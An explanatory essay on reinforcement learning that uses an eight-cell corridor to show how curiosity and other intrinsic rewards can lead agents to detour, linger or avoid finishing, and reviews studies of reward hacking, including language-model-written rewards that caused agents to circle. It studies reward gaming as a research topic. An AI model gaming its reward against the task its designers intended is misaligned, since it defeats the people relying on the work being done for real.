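# Intrinsic information rewards and off-task behaviour in reward-maximising agents

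## Task rewards, step costs and information rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, and it represents what the designer wants done. In many tasks, this reward gives the agent little guidance for a long time. In a maze, for example, it may be zero until the agent finds the exit. Designers therefore often add a second reward for novelty, surprise or knowledge gained, so that the agent explores even before it earns any reward from the task. The agent then maximises the sum of the two rewards, which may not lead to the best performance on the task. The agent may go out of its way to look at something new, stay too long where there is still something to learn, or never finish.

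### A corridor as a small model of a task

The usual mathematical description of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards for those moves. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), treats this last condition as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that affects the future. A corridor of eight cells is enough to illustrate all the parts of an MDP.

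```
[side room]--[ ]--[start]--[ ]--[ ]--[ ]--[ ]--[goal]
```

Each cell is a state. The agent can move one cell left or right, or stay where it is, and a move into an end wall leaves it in place. The goal is 5 steps to the right of the start and gives a reward of 10. The side room is 2 steps to the left, so a trip there and back takes 4 steps. Every step, including one spent standing still, incurs a step cost of 1. Reaching the goal ends the attempt, which is called an episode. A state that ends an episode is called a terminal state. Every episode begins at the start.

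A policy is a rule, such as "always move right", that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. We can compare policies by their return, a single number equal to the sum of the rewards over time, with later rewards multiplied by higher powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 1 there is no discounting, and the direct route to the goal returns 10 − 5 = 5. With γ = 0.9 it returns about 2.47, because the reward of 10 arrives on the fifth step and shrinks to 6.56, while the step costs, most of which come earlier, shrink only from 5 to 4.10. When outcomes are random, the best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

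The 10 at the goal is the task reward, which expresses what the designer wants done. Research papers usually call it the extrinsic reward. The agent also receives −1 for every step, a fixed negative reward called a step cost. Sutton and Barto's chapter gives −1 per step as a common choice for mazes, because it encourages the agent to get out quickly. The task reward and step costs together make up the task return. In the corridor, the direct route has the highest possible task return, which is 5.

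### Why designers add a reward for information

An agent that has not yet reached the goal has received the same reward of −1 after every action, so its rewards do not indicate which actions lead there. It first has to reach the goal by chance. If it picks among its three actions at random, it goes straight to the goal in one episode out of 243 and takes 75 steps on average to reach it. If the goal is 50 steps away instead of 5, the average rises to 4,125. Reaching the goal takes much longer where mistakes undo progress. If the agent has two actions in each cell, the wrong one sends it back to the start, and the goal is 20 correct moves away, an agent acting at random needs about 2.1 million steps on average.

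Rewards this rare are called sparse, and both large and toy systems can fail to learn from them. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) found in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to represent what the agent has learned, mostly fails when rewards are scattered around the environment. The agent may never learn a workable policy (*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, 2025).

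An information reward gives the agent feedback in the meantime. It might be higher for states that the agent has seldom visited, or be given whenever the agent's predictions turn out wrong. Papers also call it intrinsic reward, an exploration bonus or curiosity. According to Aubret and colleagues, the task reward comes from a fixed function of the environment, regardless of the agent's past experience, while an information reward depends on that experience. For example, an agent that gets a bonus for entering a new side room gets none on its second visit, though the cell is the same. The agent's position therefore no longer suffices as the state, because the reward now depends on what the agent has already seen. Almost all the methods in use have this property, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, and in many of them the reward depends on the agent's entire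 training history.

The standard way to combine the two is a weighted sum:

combined reward = task reward − step cost + λ × information reward

The bonus weight λ sets how much the information reward counts. Some papers also put a weight on the task reward, but one weight is enough, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies. The learning algorithm needs no change. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the idea that the same learning process works on either kind of reward. This is convenient, but it also causes problems, because nothing in the sum marks which part comes from the task.

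Curiosity of this kind dates from about 1990. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, describes an early scheme that rewarded the agent whenever its "world model", a component that learns to predict the environment's reactions, made a bad prediction. As the model's errors shrank, so did the reward, and the agent moved on. In a partly random environment, however, the errors never shrink, and the agent keeps returning to what it cannot learn, a difficulty later known as the noisy television. Schmidhuber therefore rewarded improvements in the model's reliability instead, and added this reward to any external reward. In an artificial world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic, the model's error fell up to 10 times faster than with random search. This result does not show how well a curious agent does a job. In a short history of the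 idea, *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, Schmidhuber (2005) reports other experiments in which curiosity did speed up the collection of external reward. He assumes there that building a world model is worth doing, and sets aside the worry that "curiosity may kill the cat".

### When the agent leaves the task

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a distant goal. They added a shaping reward, which rewards partial progress. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their recollection that the first version rewarded driving towards the goal and did not punish driving away from it. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around the starting point, earning reward on the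 part of each circle that headed towards the goal and losing none on the rest. Klassen illustrates the problem with a few states in a row, where each step gives a reward of −1, most steps in the right direction give an extra 3, and the last step, into the goal, gives 100. One step forward and one step back then give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth forever collects more reward than any agent that stops at the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known "bugs" in shaping to added rewards that are not potential-based, a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. The bicycle agent was rewarded for progress rather than information, but the same arithmetic applies to any added reward that an agent can collect repeatedly.

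*Finite Markov Decision Processes* contains a general warning against such rewards. A reward should specify what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. For example, a chess program that earns reward for taking pieces might find a way to take them but lose the game. An information reward specifies part of the "how", because it rewards the agent for looking around as a way to find the goal. The agent may then look around even when this keeps it from reaching the goal.

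Off-task behaviour is behaviour that raises the combined return while lowering the task return. It comes in three forms, each of which can occur in the corridor with a different information reward in the side room. The amounts below include the weight λ, and there is no discounting.

If the room yields 6 on the first visit in an episode and nothing after that, the agent makes a detour: it looks into the room, walks back and goes on to the goal, taking 9 steps in all. If the reward instead fades with each step the agent spends there, from 6 to 3 to 1.5 to 0.75, the agent stays for two extra steps and then leaves, because another step in the room is worth taking only while it yields more than the step cost of 1. If the room yields 2 on every step the agent spends there, the agent avoids the goal, because reaching it would end the episode and stop the rewards. To keep that case finite, suppose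 the designer stops every episode after 50 steps.

| Behaviour | Steps | Task return | Information reward | Combined return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Detour | 9 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Lingering | 11 | −1 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Avoiding the end | 50 | −50 | 98 | 48 |

Even if the agent in the last row left the room at the last possible moment and collected the 10 on step 50, it would earn only 44. The forms of off-task behaviour also differ in how easily a designer notices them. An agent that avoids ending the episode is easy to notice because it fails to reach the goal. An agent that makes a detour or lingers still reaches the goal in every episode, so a success rate of 100% can hide a large loss in task return.

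A visit to the side room can sometimes serve the task. Suppose the room had a back door, unknown to the agent, that opened one step from the goal. The route through the room would then take 3 steps and return 7. An agent that spent 4 steps looking inside would save 2 steps in every later episode, making up the 4 steps after two episodes. Exploration that raises later task return is part of doing the task well, even when it looks wasteful within a single episode. A comparison of returns with and without the visit must therefore cover all the episodes in which the agent can use what it learned.

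Off-task behaviour is a special case of what the safety literature calls reward hacking, where an agent finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the reward itself is flawed and cases where the agent exploits a bug or an omission in its environment, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. The corridor is a case of flawed reward. It is unusually easy to study because the designer added the extra term deliberately and can track the two parts of the reward separately. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses a small artificial world for a similar reason. The experimenter builds in the gap between the stated reward and the true aim, and can therefore measure exactly how much a remedy closes it.

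### The best policy and the learning agent

The table shows what an agent would do if it had already worked out the best policy for the combined reward. The states, the rewards and the discount factor are enough to calculate that policy. An agent that is still learning may behave differently, because its behaviour also depends on the algorithm, how long training lasts, and what the agent happens to come across first.

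In the corridor, an agent's learned behaviour can differ greatly from the best policy. Suppose the side room yields 3 on the first visit in each episode. A detour then has a combined return of 1 + 3 = 4, less than the 5 of the direct route, so the best policy ignores the room. But the room is 2 steps from the start and the goal is 5, so an agent that moves at random reaches the room first with probability 5/7. Until it finds the goal, going to the room is the best option it has found, and the more firmly it learns to go left, the less often it will try going right. An agent may also do its task properly for a long time only because it has not yet discovered the reward that would draw it away.

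*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports a similar result in experiments with a bounded "homeostatic" reward, which an agent earns by keeping an internal quantity near a set level. The agents could also take an action that tampered with this reward but did nothing for the task. The best policy for the combined reward tampers once or twice per episode and still solves the task, but agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, failed to learn the task. Someone who only calculated the best policy would therefore have judged the combined reward nearly harmless.

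A similar concern arises in training language models to reason. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) adds a reward for varied answers, in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. It warns that the model may still favour variety over correctness during training, because correct answers to hard problems are rare while different ones are easy to produce. The method therefore caps the diversity reward and gradually lowers its weight over training.

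## When an added reward changes the best policy

Whether an agent that maximises the combined reward still does its task depends on the size of the information reward, how often the agent can collect it, how far out of the way it is, the penalty for each step, and how the episode ends. We can calculate the effect of each factor in the corridor. These calculations are for the best policy, and the bonus b includes the weight λ.

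### A bonus that pays once

Suppose the side room pays b on the first visit in each episode and nothing afterwards. The direct route returns 5, and the 9-step detour returns 10 + b − 9 = 1 + b. The detour is therefore the best policy when b exceeds 4, which is the cost of the four extra steps. If the room lies at the end of a dead end d steps off the route, and each step costs c, the agent walks d steps in and d steps out, and the detour is worth taking when

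b > 2dc

The goal's reward does not appear in this condition because the agent collects it whether or not it takes the detour. Raising that reward from 10 to 1,000 to make the task matter more would therefore leave the detour as attractive as before.

With discounting, the size of the goal's reward does matter, because the detour delays it. At γ = 0.95, the direct route returns 3.62 and the detour returns 0.95b − 0.76, so the detour is better only if the bonus b exceeds about 4.61. If the goal's reward were 1,000, b would have to exceed about 162.

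### A bonus that pays on every step

Now suppose the agent receives a reward of b for every step it stands still in the room but, unlike in the earlier table, no added reward for entering. Each step carries a penalty of 1, so standing still there nets b − 1 per step. Assume there is no discounting or time limit. If b is greater than the step penalty, the total grows without limit, and staying forever beats any reward the goal could offer. If b is less than the penalty, the agent loses reward on every step in the room and should leave.

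A bonus barely above the threshold outweighs the agent's losses only after many steps. With b = 1.1, the agent gains a net 0.1 per step in the room. It gives up a return of 5 by going there and loses 2 on the walk, so it has to stay for 70 steps to break even.

Discounting makes the value of staying finite. At γ = 0.95, a net reward of b − 1 on every future step is worth (b − 1)/(1 − 0.95) = 20(b − 1). An agent already in the room is 7 steps from the goal and compares two returns:

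leave: 10 × 0.95⁶ − (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 7.35 − 6.03 = 1.32

stay: 20(b − 1)

Staying is better when b exceeds 1 + 1.32/20, or about 1.07. An agent at the start is closer to the goal and has to walk two steps before the room pays anything:

go to the goal: 10 × 0.95⁴ − (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁴) = 8.15 − 4.52 = 3.62

go to the room and stay: 0.95² × 20b − 20 = 18.05b − 20

Its threshold is 23.62/18.05, or about 1.31. (If the arriving step paid as well, it would be 1.24.)

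With a bonus of 1.2, an agent at the start does best by walking to the goal, but an agent already in the room does best by never leaving. A designer who worked out only the best route from the start would miss the second case, which could arise if the agent wandered into the room while exploring.

For an agent k steps from the room and n steps from a goal worth G, the same comparison gives

b > γⁿ⁻ᵏ × (c + G(1 − γ)/γ)

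In the corridor, the threshold rises by about 11% with each cell closer to the goal and reaches 1.97 in the last cell before it. If the room gave a reward of 2 per step, an agent one step from the goal would do better to walk six steps back.

Heavier discounting does not reliably prevent off-task behaviour. At γ = 0.8 the threshold rises to 1.79 at the start but falls to 0.73 in the room, which is less than the step cost. A goal seven steps away is discounted so heavily that walking to it returns −1.33, so the agent loses less by standing still for any bonus above the threshold.

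### Endings, time limits and free steps

Suppose that reaching the goal immediately returned the agent to the start instead of ending the episode, and the task went on forever. The agent would then earn 10 every five steps by taking the direct route, or 2 per step, and b per step by standing in the room. Without discounting, staying is better only if b exceeds 2. A bonus given in the room once per round would have to exceed 8, instead of 4, to change the best policy.

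The step cost has dropped out of both conditions, because the agent now incurs it on every step whatever it does. A constant penalty that stops when the episode ends favours finishing early. In a discounted task that never ends, the same penalty lowers the return of every policy by the same amount, so it does not change which policy is best. Wu, Kang and Yin (2026) make this distinction in *IncentRL* for penalties that steer an agent towards outcomes its designer prefers.

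A time limit caps what the agent can collect. With the earlier limit of 50 steps and no discounting, the agent can go straight to the goal for a total reward of 5, stand in the room and leave just in time to reach the goal on step 50 for 41b − 40, or stand there to the end for 48b − 50. Standing in the room is better than going straight to the goal when b exceeds about 1.10, and staying to the end is best when b exceeds about 1.43. With a limit of 10 steps, b must exceed about 1.88 before standing in the room is better than going straight to the goal.

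These figures assume that the agent knows how much time is left and that rewards after the limit don't count. Many learning algorithms add an estimate of future reward to the last reward they observe, unless the task has ended. Wu and colleagues warn that a program has to distinguish a task that has ended from one that has been interrupted. If it treats the time limit as an interruption, the agent learns as though it could stay in the room forever, and the thresholds without a time limit apply again.

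With a step cost of zero and no discounting, any positive one-time bonus makes the detour the best policy. The detour is harmless because the agent receives 10 at the goal whenever it arrives, and it is not off-task behaviour by the definition used here. Any positive repeated bonus, however, keeps the agent in the room forever, and the task return falls from 10 to 0. With discounting, delay reduces the return even when the step cost is zero. At γ = 0.95, a one-time bonus must exceed 1.59 to change the best policy, while a repeated bonus must exceed 0.45 when the agent is at the start, or 0.37 when it is already in the room.

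### How far a step cost can help

If a repeated bonus keeps the agent in the room, raising the step penalty above the bonus removes that incentive but also makes the task less attractive. Suppose the agent can take an exit at the start that ends the episode at once with a return of 0. In a real task, this exit could be any quick failure, such as a robot falling over.

Going to the goal returns 10 − 5c, so the agent prefers the exit once c is above 2. Standing in the room stops being worthwhile only once c is above b. Without discounting, a step cost that prevents both has to satisfy

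b < c < 2

If b is 1.5, a step cost c of 1.75 gets the agent to the goal, because reaching the goal returns 1.25 and each step in the room loses 0.25. If b is 2 or more, no step cost does this, because the agent lingers in the room when c is below b and quits when c is above 2. At some values of c, it would do either.

For a goal worth G that is n steps away, the upper limit on the step cost is G/n. If the goal is worth 10 and is 50 steps away, the step cost must be below 0.2, so it can only offset repeated bonuses below 0.2. One-time bonuses are easier to offset. In the corridor, the step cost must be between b/4 and 2 for a one-time bonus b, which is possible for any bonus below 8. A designer who penalises a language-model agent for each tool call has a similar problem, because the agent can avoid the penalty by answering immediately.

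Within the window, a small penalty per step may help an agent learn. Wu and colleagues trained agents on DoorKey-8×8, a grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and added a penalty that grew with the distance to the goal. With a weight of 0.01, the agents succeeded in 98% of episodes on average after two million steps, against 90.5% without the penalty. The penalty formula gives about 2.76 even at the goal, so part of the penalty was in effect a constant 0.028 or so per step. The experiment had three training runs per setting and no version with only a constant penalty, so it cannot separate the effect of the constant part from that of the distance-based part.

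### How much task return the agent can lose

The corridor is one small environment, but a general limit on the damage follows from what "best" means. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, point out that maximising the weighted sum does not guarantee the highest task return. Write T(π) for the expected task return of a policy π, including step costs, and I(π) for its expected return from the information reward before weighting. Let π₁ be the best policy for the task and π₂ the best policy for the combined reward. Since π₂ does at least as well as π₁ on the combined reward,

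T(π₂) + λI(π₂) ≥ T(π₁) + λI(π₁)

and moving the terms around gives

T(π₁) − T(π₂) ≤ λ × [I(π₂) − I(π₁)]

The task return lost is at most λ times the extra information return that the agent gains by changing its policy. The three cases in the earlier table are within this limit: the detour reduced task return by 4 and added 6 of weighted information reward, lingering reduced it by 6 and added 10.5, and avoiding the end reduced it by 55 and added 98. With a one-time bonus just above 4, the loss almost equals the limit, so no tighter bound of this form can hold in general.

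The same reasoning shows that raising λ never improves the task return of the best combined policy. A larger weight never lowers the best policy's information return. The old policy was optimal at the old weight, so if its information return is no higher than the new policy's, its task return must be at least as high. This result covers only optimal policies, and an agent that is still learning may well do better at the task with a larger weight.

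Wu and colleagues prove the bound for their penalty and add a cruder version that can be calculated without knowing the policies. If the information reward always lies between 0 and a maximum M per step, the loss is at most λM/(1 − γ). This limit is 20λM at γ = 0.95 and 100λM at γ = 0.99, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the agent gives more weight to future rewards. If training ends with a policy whose combined return is within ε of the best, the limit grows by ε. But nobody knows ε for a real training run, and the proof assumes the reward stays fixed during training.

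A related condition guarantees that the best policy survives unchanged. Suppose that in every state one action is best for the task, and let Δ be the smallest margin by which it beats the next best. The margin compares taking each action once and acting as well as possible for the task afterwards. Adding the information reward raises the value of any action by something between 0 and λM/(1 − γ). Even if the best action gains nothing and its rival gains the maximum, the best action stays ahead when

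λM/(1 − γ) < Δ

This condition is sufficient but can be far stricter than necessary. In the corridor at γ = 0.95, the smallest margin is in the side room, where leaving at once is worth about 1.07 more than waiting one step. The condition guarantees safety only for a repeated bonus below 0.053, but the true threshold in the room is 1.07, twenty times higher. The gap arises because the proof compares a lifetime of bonuses with the value lost by wasting a single step, although an agent would have to waste a step for each bonus it collected.

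If two actions are equally good for the task, Δ is zero and no positive weight meets the condition. Wu and colleagues give an example with two such actions, where even the smallest difference in penalty makes the agent prefer one of them. The set of best policies shrinks, but the agent loses no task return.

### When one reward can stand in for another

Even if an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged, it may cause other policies to be ranked wrongly for the task, and training usually stops short of the best policy. In the earlier case, the side room gives a reward of 3 once per episode, which is too little to make the detour optimal. Suppose one agent takes the detour and another ignores the room but wastes two steps, on average, before going to the goal. The detour returns 1 on the task alone and 4 with the added reward, while wasting the steps returns 3 either way. An agent that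 switched from wasting steps to taking the detour would improve its combined return but get worse at the task.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines two rewards as hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, even if one reward treats two policies as equal and the other prefers one of them.

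Their main theorem shows that two rewards are rarely unhackable when the agent can choose its action probabilities freely. If two rewards are unhackable on the set of all such policies, then at least one of them gives every policy the same return, or both rank all policies identically. The theorem also covers any smaller set that contains some policy together with all slight variations of it. It therefore still applies when we consider only policies within some fixed distance of the best return, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

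The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a linear function of its visit counts, which measure how often, with discounting, the policy takes each action in each state. The return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. Small changes in the action probabilities can shift the visit counts in every direction that the environment allows. If the two returns do not rise in the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the same theorem from a more general one that also covers agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment.

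The theorem implies that, unless an added information reward cancels the task reward altogether, it either keeps the whole ranking of policies, as potential-based shaping does, or reverses the order of at least one pair. The theorem assumes a finite environment and a reward that depends only on the current state and action, so it applies to a bonus for first visits only if the state records which rooms the agent has already visited.

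When the set of policies is finite, a reward can differ from the owner's in more ways without reversing the owner's ranking of policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any of three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner when clean. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, never reverses the owner's ranking. A reward for the attic alone does, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

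They also prove that for any reward and any finite set with at least two policies that differ in their visit counts, there is a second reward that is unhackable with the first and neither ranks the policies identically to it nor treats them all as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this result by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a second reward can only rank them as the first does, reverse that ranking or treat them as equal.

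A single reversed pair of policies makes two rewards hackable, however small the difference and however unlikely the agent is to learn either policy. Skalse and colleagues say that this definition is arguably too strict, and that hackability far from guarantees hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) instead speak of hacking only if the best policy for the stand-in reward does worse at the true task than a reference policy. Their definition applies to stand-ins that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as less strict.

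Whether a detour counts as a failure then depends on the policy it is compared with. An agent that moves at random through the corridor needs 75 steps on average, so its task return averages −65. A detour with a task return of 1 is an improvement on random movement but a failure compared with the direct route.

The bound from the last section can also limit the size of a reversal. If policy A has a higher combined return than policy B but a lower task return, then A's shortfall in task return is smaller than λ times its lead in information return. In the example with a bonus of 3, the shortfall was 2.

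### Rewards that depend only on the state

Malomgré and Simoens (2025), in *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration*, train neural networks on states that an expert visited and reward the agent for being in similar states. They argue in an appendix that this reward cannot change which policies are best, because it depends on the state and not on the action. The same argument would remove the problem for the large class of added rewards that depend only on the state.

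The argument correctly splits a policy's value under the combined reward into its value from the task and its value from the added reward, and the second part depends only on which states the policy visits. But the policy determines which states the agent visits, so the second part differs between policies. The conclusion that it does not affect their ranking therefore doesn't follow. The equation given for the difference between two policies includes the difference in added reward, which would have to be zero for the conclusion to hold.

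A reward that depends only on the state can change the best policy. In the corridor, the repeated bonus in the side room depends only on the cell the agent is in, and staying there becomes the best policy once b is large enough. The reward of 10 for being at the goal also depends only on the state, and a designer can use such a reward to set a task only because it can change the best policy.

The next part of the same appendix gives another counterexample, with six states in a row. The agent gets an added reward of 1 in each of the first three states and in the last, which also gives a task reward of 10 and ends the episode. Malomgré and Simoens warn that the agent may become trapped among the early states and never reach the large reward.

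With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, however, an agent that starts in the first state and moves back and forth between the first two states earns a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Going straight to the end earns 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 11 × 0.99⁵, or about 13.4. Moving back and forth is therefore the better policy, and no improvement in the learning algorithm would fix this behaviour.

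Malomgré and Simoens cite the 1999 paper on policy invariance in their appendix, but Ng, Harada and Russell proved something much narrower than they claim there. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that, apart from rescaling the reward, the only change guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment is adding a difference in potential between successive states. In the main text, Malomgré and Simoens make a weaker claim, that the optimum stays the same if the added reward fades to zero. That is true of the final objective, but only because it no longer includes the added reward.

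The experiments show signs of the problem. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the networks classified states near the start as expert-like but gave little guidance beyond them, and agents stayed close to the start. In Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, a loose threshold made many states count as expert-like, and agents collected nearly the maximum added reward but little task reward.

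### Repeated bonuses in rewards written by language models

Designers now also ask language models to write added rewards. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a task description and had it write a program that adjusts the reward at every step. They then trained agents on the adjusted reward with PPO. The main experiment covered nine grid worlds and four simulated robot tasks, mostly with ten training runs per setting. The language model either wrote the program in one attempt or could revise it up to three times after short trial runs.

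One program for DoorKey-8×8 gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every forward step. The agent walked in circles, collected a high total reward and solved the task in about 5% of episodes. Wang and colleagues call this failure reward flooding, and note that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes in tasks that end. A bonus given once for a milestone, such as picking up the key, cannot accumulate this way, but it can still change which route the agent prefers.

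The corridor formula shows why such a small amount is enough. These grid worlds give a reward of at most 1 for success and have no explicit step penalty, and the agents trained with γ = 0.99. Under these conditions, the threshold at which a bonus on every step outweighs the goal is about 0.01 per step or lower. With a bonus of 0.02 per forward step, an agent that always moved forward would collect a discounted total of 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, twice the maximum goal reward. Turning earns no bonus, so a circling agent collects somewhat less, but it can turn on nearly half its steps and still collect more than the goal reward.

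The table gives the average success rate over the last 100 training episodes for five of the grid worlds. The last column shows results for an agent with a standard information reward, random network distillation (RND). RND rewards the agent when a neural network fails to predict the output of a second, fixed network, which tends to happen in unfamiliar states.

| Task | No added reward | Language model, one attempt | Language model, revised | Written by hand | RND, weight 0.1 |
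|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 13.2% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% | 10.4% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% | 52.3% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% | 6.1% |

Added rewards helped most where the agent rarely succeeded without them. In LavaGap and FourRooms, every added reward gave a lower average than no added reward. Results from a single attempt also varied widely. On DoorKey-8×8, the standard deviation between runs was 47 percentage points, and almost all of the variation came from which program the language model wrote.

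In one case on DoorKey-8×8, the first reward program gave the agent a reward of 0.01 for each step it held the key, and the agent succeeded in 29% of trial episodes. The language model removed that bonus and added rewards for progress through the grid, and the success rate rose to 67%. After further revisions, an agent trained on the final program succeeded in 99% of episodes. Several things changed at once, so the case does not show how much of the gain came from removing the bonus.

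The controls also weaken the evidence that revision itself helps. The revision prompt warned against per-step bonuses and other common mistakes, but the single-attempt prompt did not. When Wang and colleagues gave three language models the same warnings from the start, revision raised the average in five of six comparisons, but none of the differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

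Their automatic check for reward hacking was also unreliable. It flagged trial runs with an average reward above 0.5 and a success rate below 20%. In a small test with three runs per setting, switching it off raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. A high combined return with little success can indicate off-task behaviour, but it can also come from an agent that is still learning and has begun to collect useful intermediate rewards.

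The RND results depended heavily on the bonus weight. In a separate test on DoorKey-5×5, agents succeeded in 100% of episodes with a weight of 0.01, 14.8% with 0.1 and 4.5% with 0.5. On DoorKey-8×8, the success rate was at or below 1% with all three weights.

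## Which information rewards run out and which do not

Most information rewards change with what the agent has already seen, so they fall between a one-time bonus, which can cause a detour, and a bonus given on every step, which can keep the agent from ever reaching the goal. The harm such a reward can do depends on whether the reward for another visit eventually falls below the per-step penalty, so that the agent leaves, and on whether the total the agent can collect is bounded.

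The table lists six common measures, before multiplication by the bonus weight. The last two columns show what happens when the agent returns to the same place many times. A random outcome here means one, such as a coin flip, that the agent could never learn to predict.

| Measure | Reward for one step | Inputs | Repeated visits, fixed outcome | Repeated visits, random outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
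| Visit count | 1/√n or 1/n | Number of visits n | Fades | Fades, if n counts places |
| Prediction error | Distance between predicted and actual observation | A model of the environment | Fades | Stays at the noise level |
| Random network distillation | Distance between the outputs of two networks | The observation | Fades | Fades only if observations recur |
| Learning progress | Error before a model update minus error after it | The model before and after | Fades | Small, but may persist |
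| Empowerment | Information that actions carry about their outcome | The effects of each action | Constant | Constant |
| Information gain | Uncertainty before an observation minus uncertainty after it | Probabilities of all hypotheses | Fades | Fades |

### Visit counts

The simplest measure gives less reward for a state the more often the agent has visited it. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that earlier work used the forms 1/n and 1/√n, where n is the number of visits.

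Suppose the side room in the corridor gives a bonus of 4/√n on the nth visit, every step that ends in the room counts as a visit, and the other cells give no bonus. Each step has a penalty of 1, and there is no discounting. The bonus is 4 on arrival, 2 on the fourth visit and 1 on the sixteenth, when it only just offsets the step penalty. The agent therefore stays for about 16 steps and collects 26.7 in bonuses. It needs 24 steps in all to reach the goal, so its task return is −14 instead of 5.

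With a weight of β and a step cost of c, the agent stays for about (β/c)² visits, so doubling the weight quadruples the number of visits. With a bonus of 4/n, it would stay for only 4 visits. In practice, the agent receives a count bonus in every cell, so the seven cells before the goal could together occupy it for about 110 steps.

The rewards shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. If the nth reward is 1/√n, the first n rewards add up to roughly 2√n. If it is 1/n, they add up to roughly the natural logarithm of n. With no step cost and no discounting, the agent would therefore never leave the room.

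How much time the agent spends in the room also depends on when the count starts. If n covers the whole of training, the agent lingers there only once, because the reward for the seventeenth visit is only 0.97. If n restarts with every episode, the agent lingers in each one and spends about 16,000 steps in the room over 1,000 episodes. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) calls these two kinds of reward lifelong and episodic. An episodic reward is as large for a familiar place as for an unexplored one if both are new in the current episode. A lifelong reward can instead overvalue a plan by giving several of its steps full credit for examining the same uncertain spot.

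Exact counts are of little use in large environments, where the agent sees few states more than once. Designers instead use pseudo-counts, which come from a model of how likely each observation is. A new observation that resembles earlier ones gets a count above zero.

### Prediction error and the noisy television

A prediction-error reward needs a model that predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. The reward is the distance between the predicted and actual observations. If the model gives probabilities, the reward can instead be the surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual observation. In a predictable place, the reward fades as the model learns what will happen.

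A fair coin is different. The best possible model gives each side a probability of ½, so every flip has a surprisal of 1 bit, however many flips the agent has seen. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, point out that with a perfect model the average reward equals the entropy of the outcome. Entropy is the average surprisal:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, so if the side room contained a machine that flipped a fair coin on every step, a weight of 2 per bit would give the agent a bonus of 2 per step, like the repeated bonus in the earlier corridor examples.

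The coin is a simple version of the noisy television, a screen of white noise with no information the agent could use. In their work on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, a random outcome, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best version of the model. A designer wants to reward only the first. Any of the other three can keep the reward from running out, as the television does, and the last two can do so even in an environment with no real randomness.

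The large-scale study put the television in a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees either way or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal. With a prediction-error reward added, they typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then added a television and an action that changed its channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently in long enough runs. An information reward that never fades does not always keep an agent from the goal, because it must also be large enough to outweigh the goal reward.

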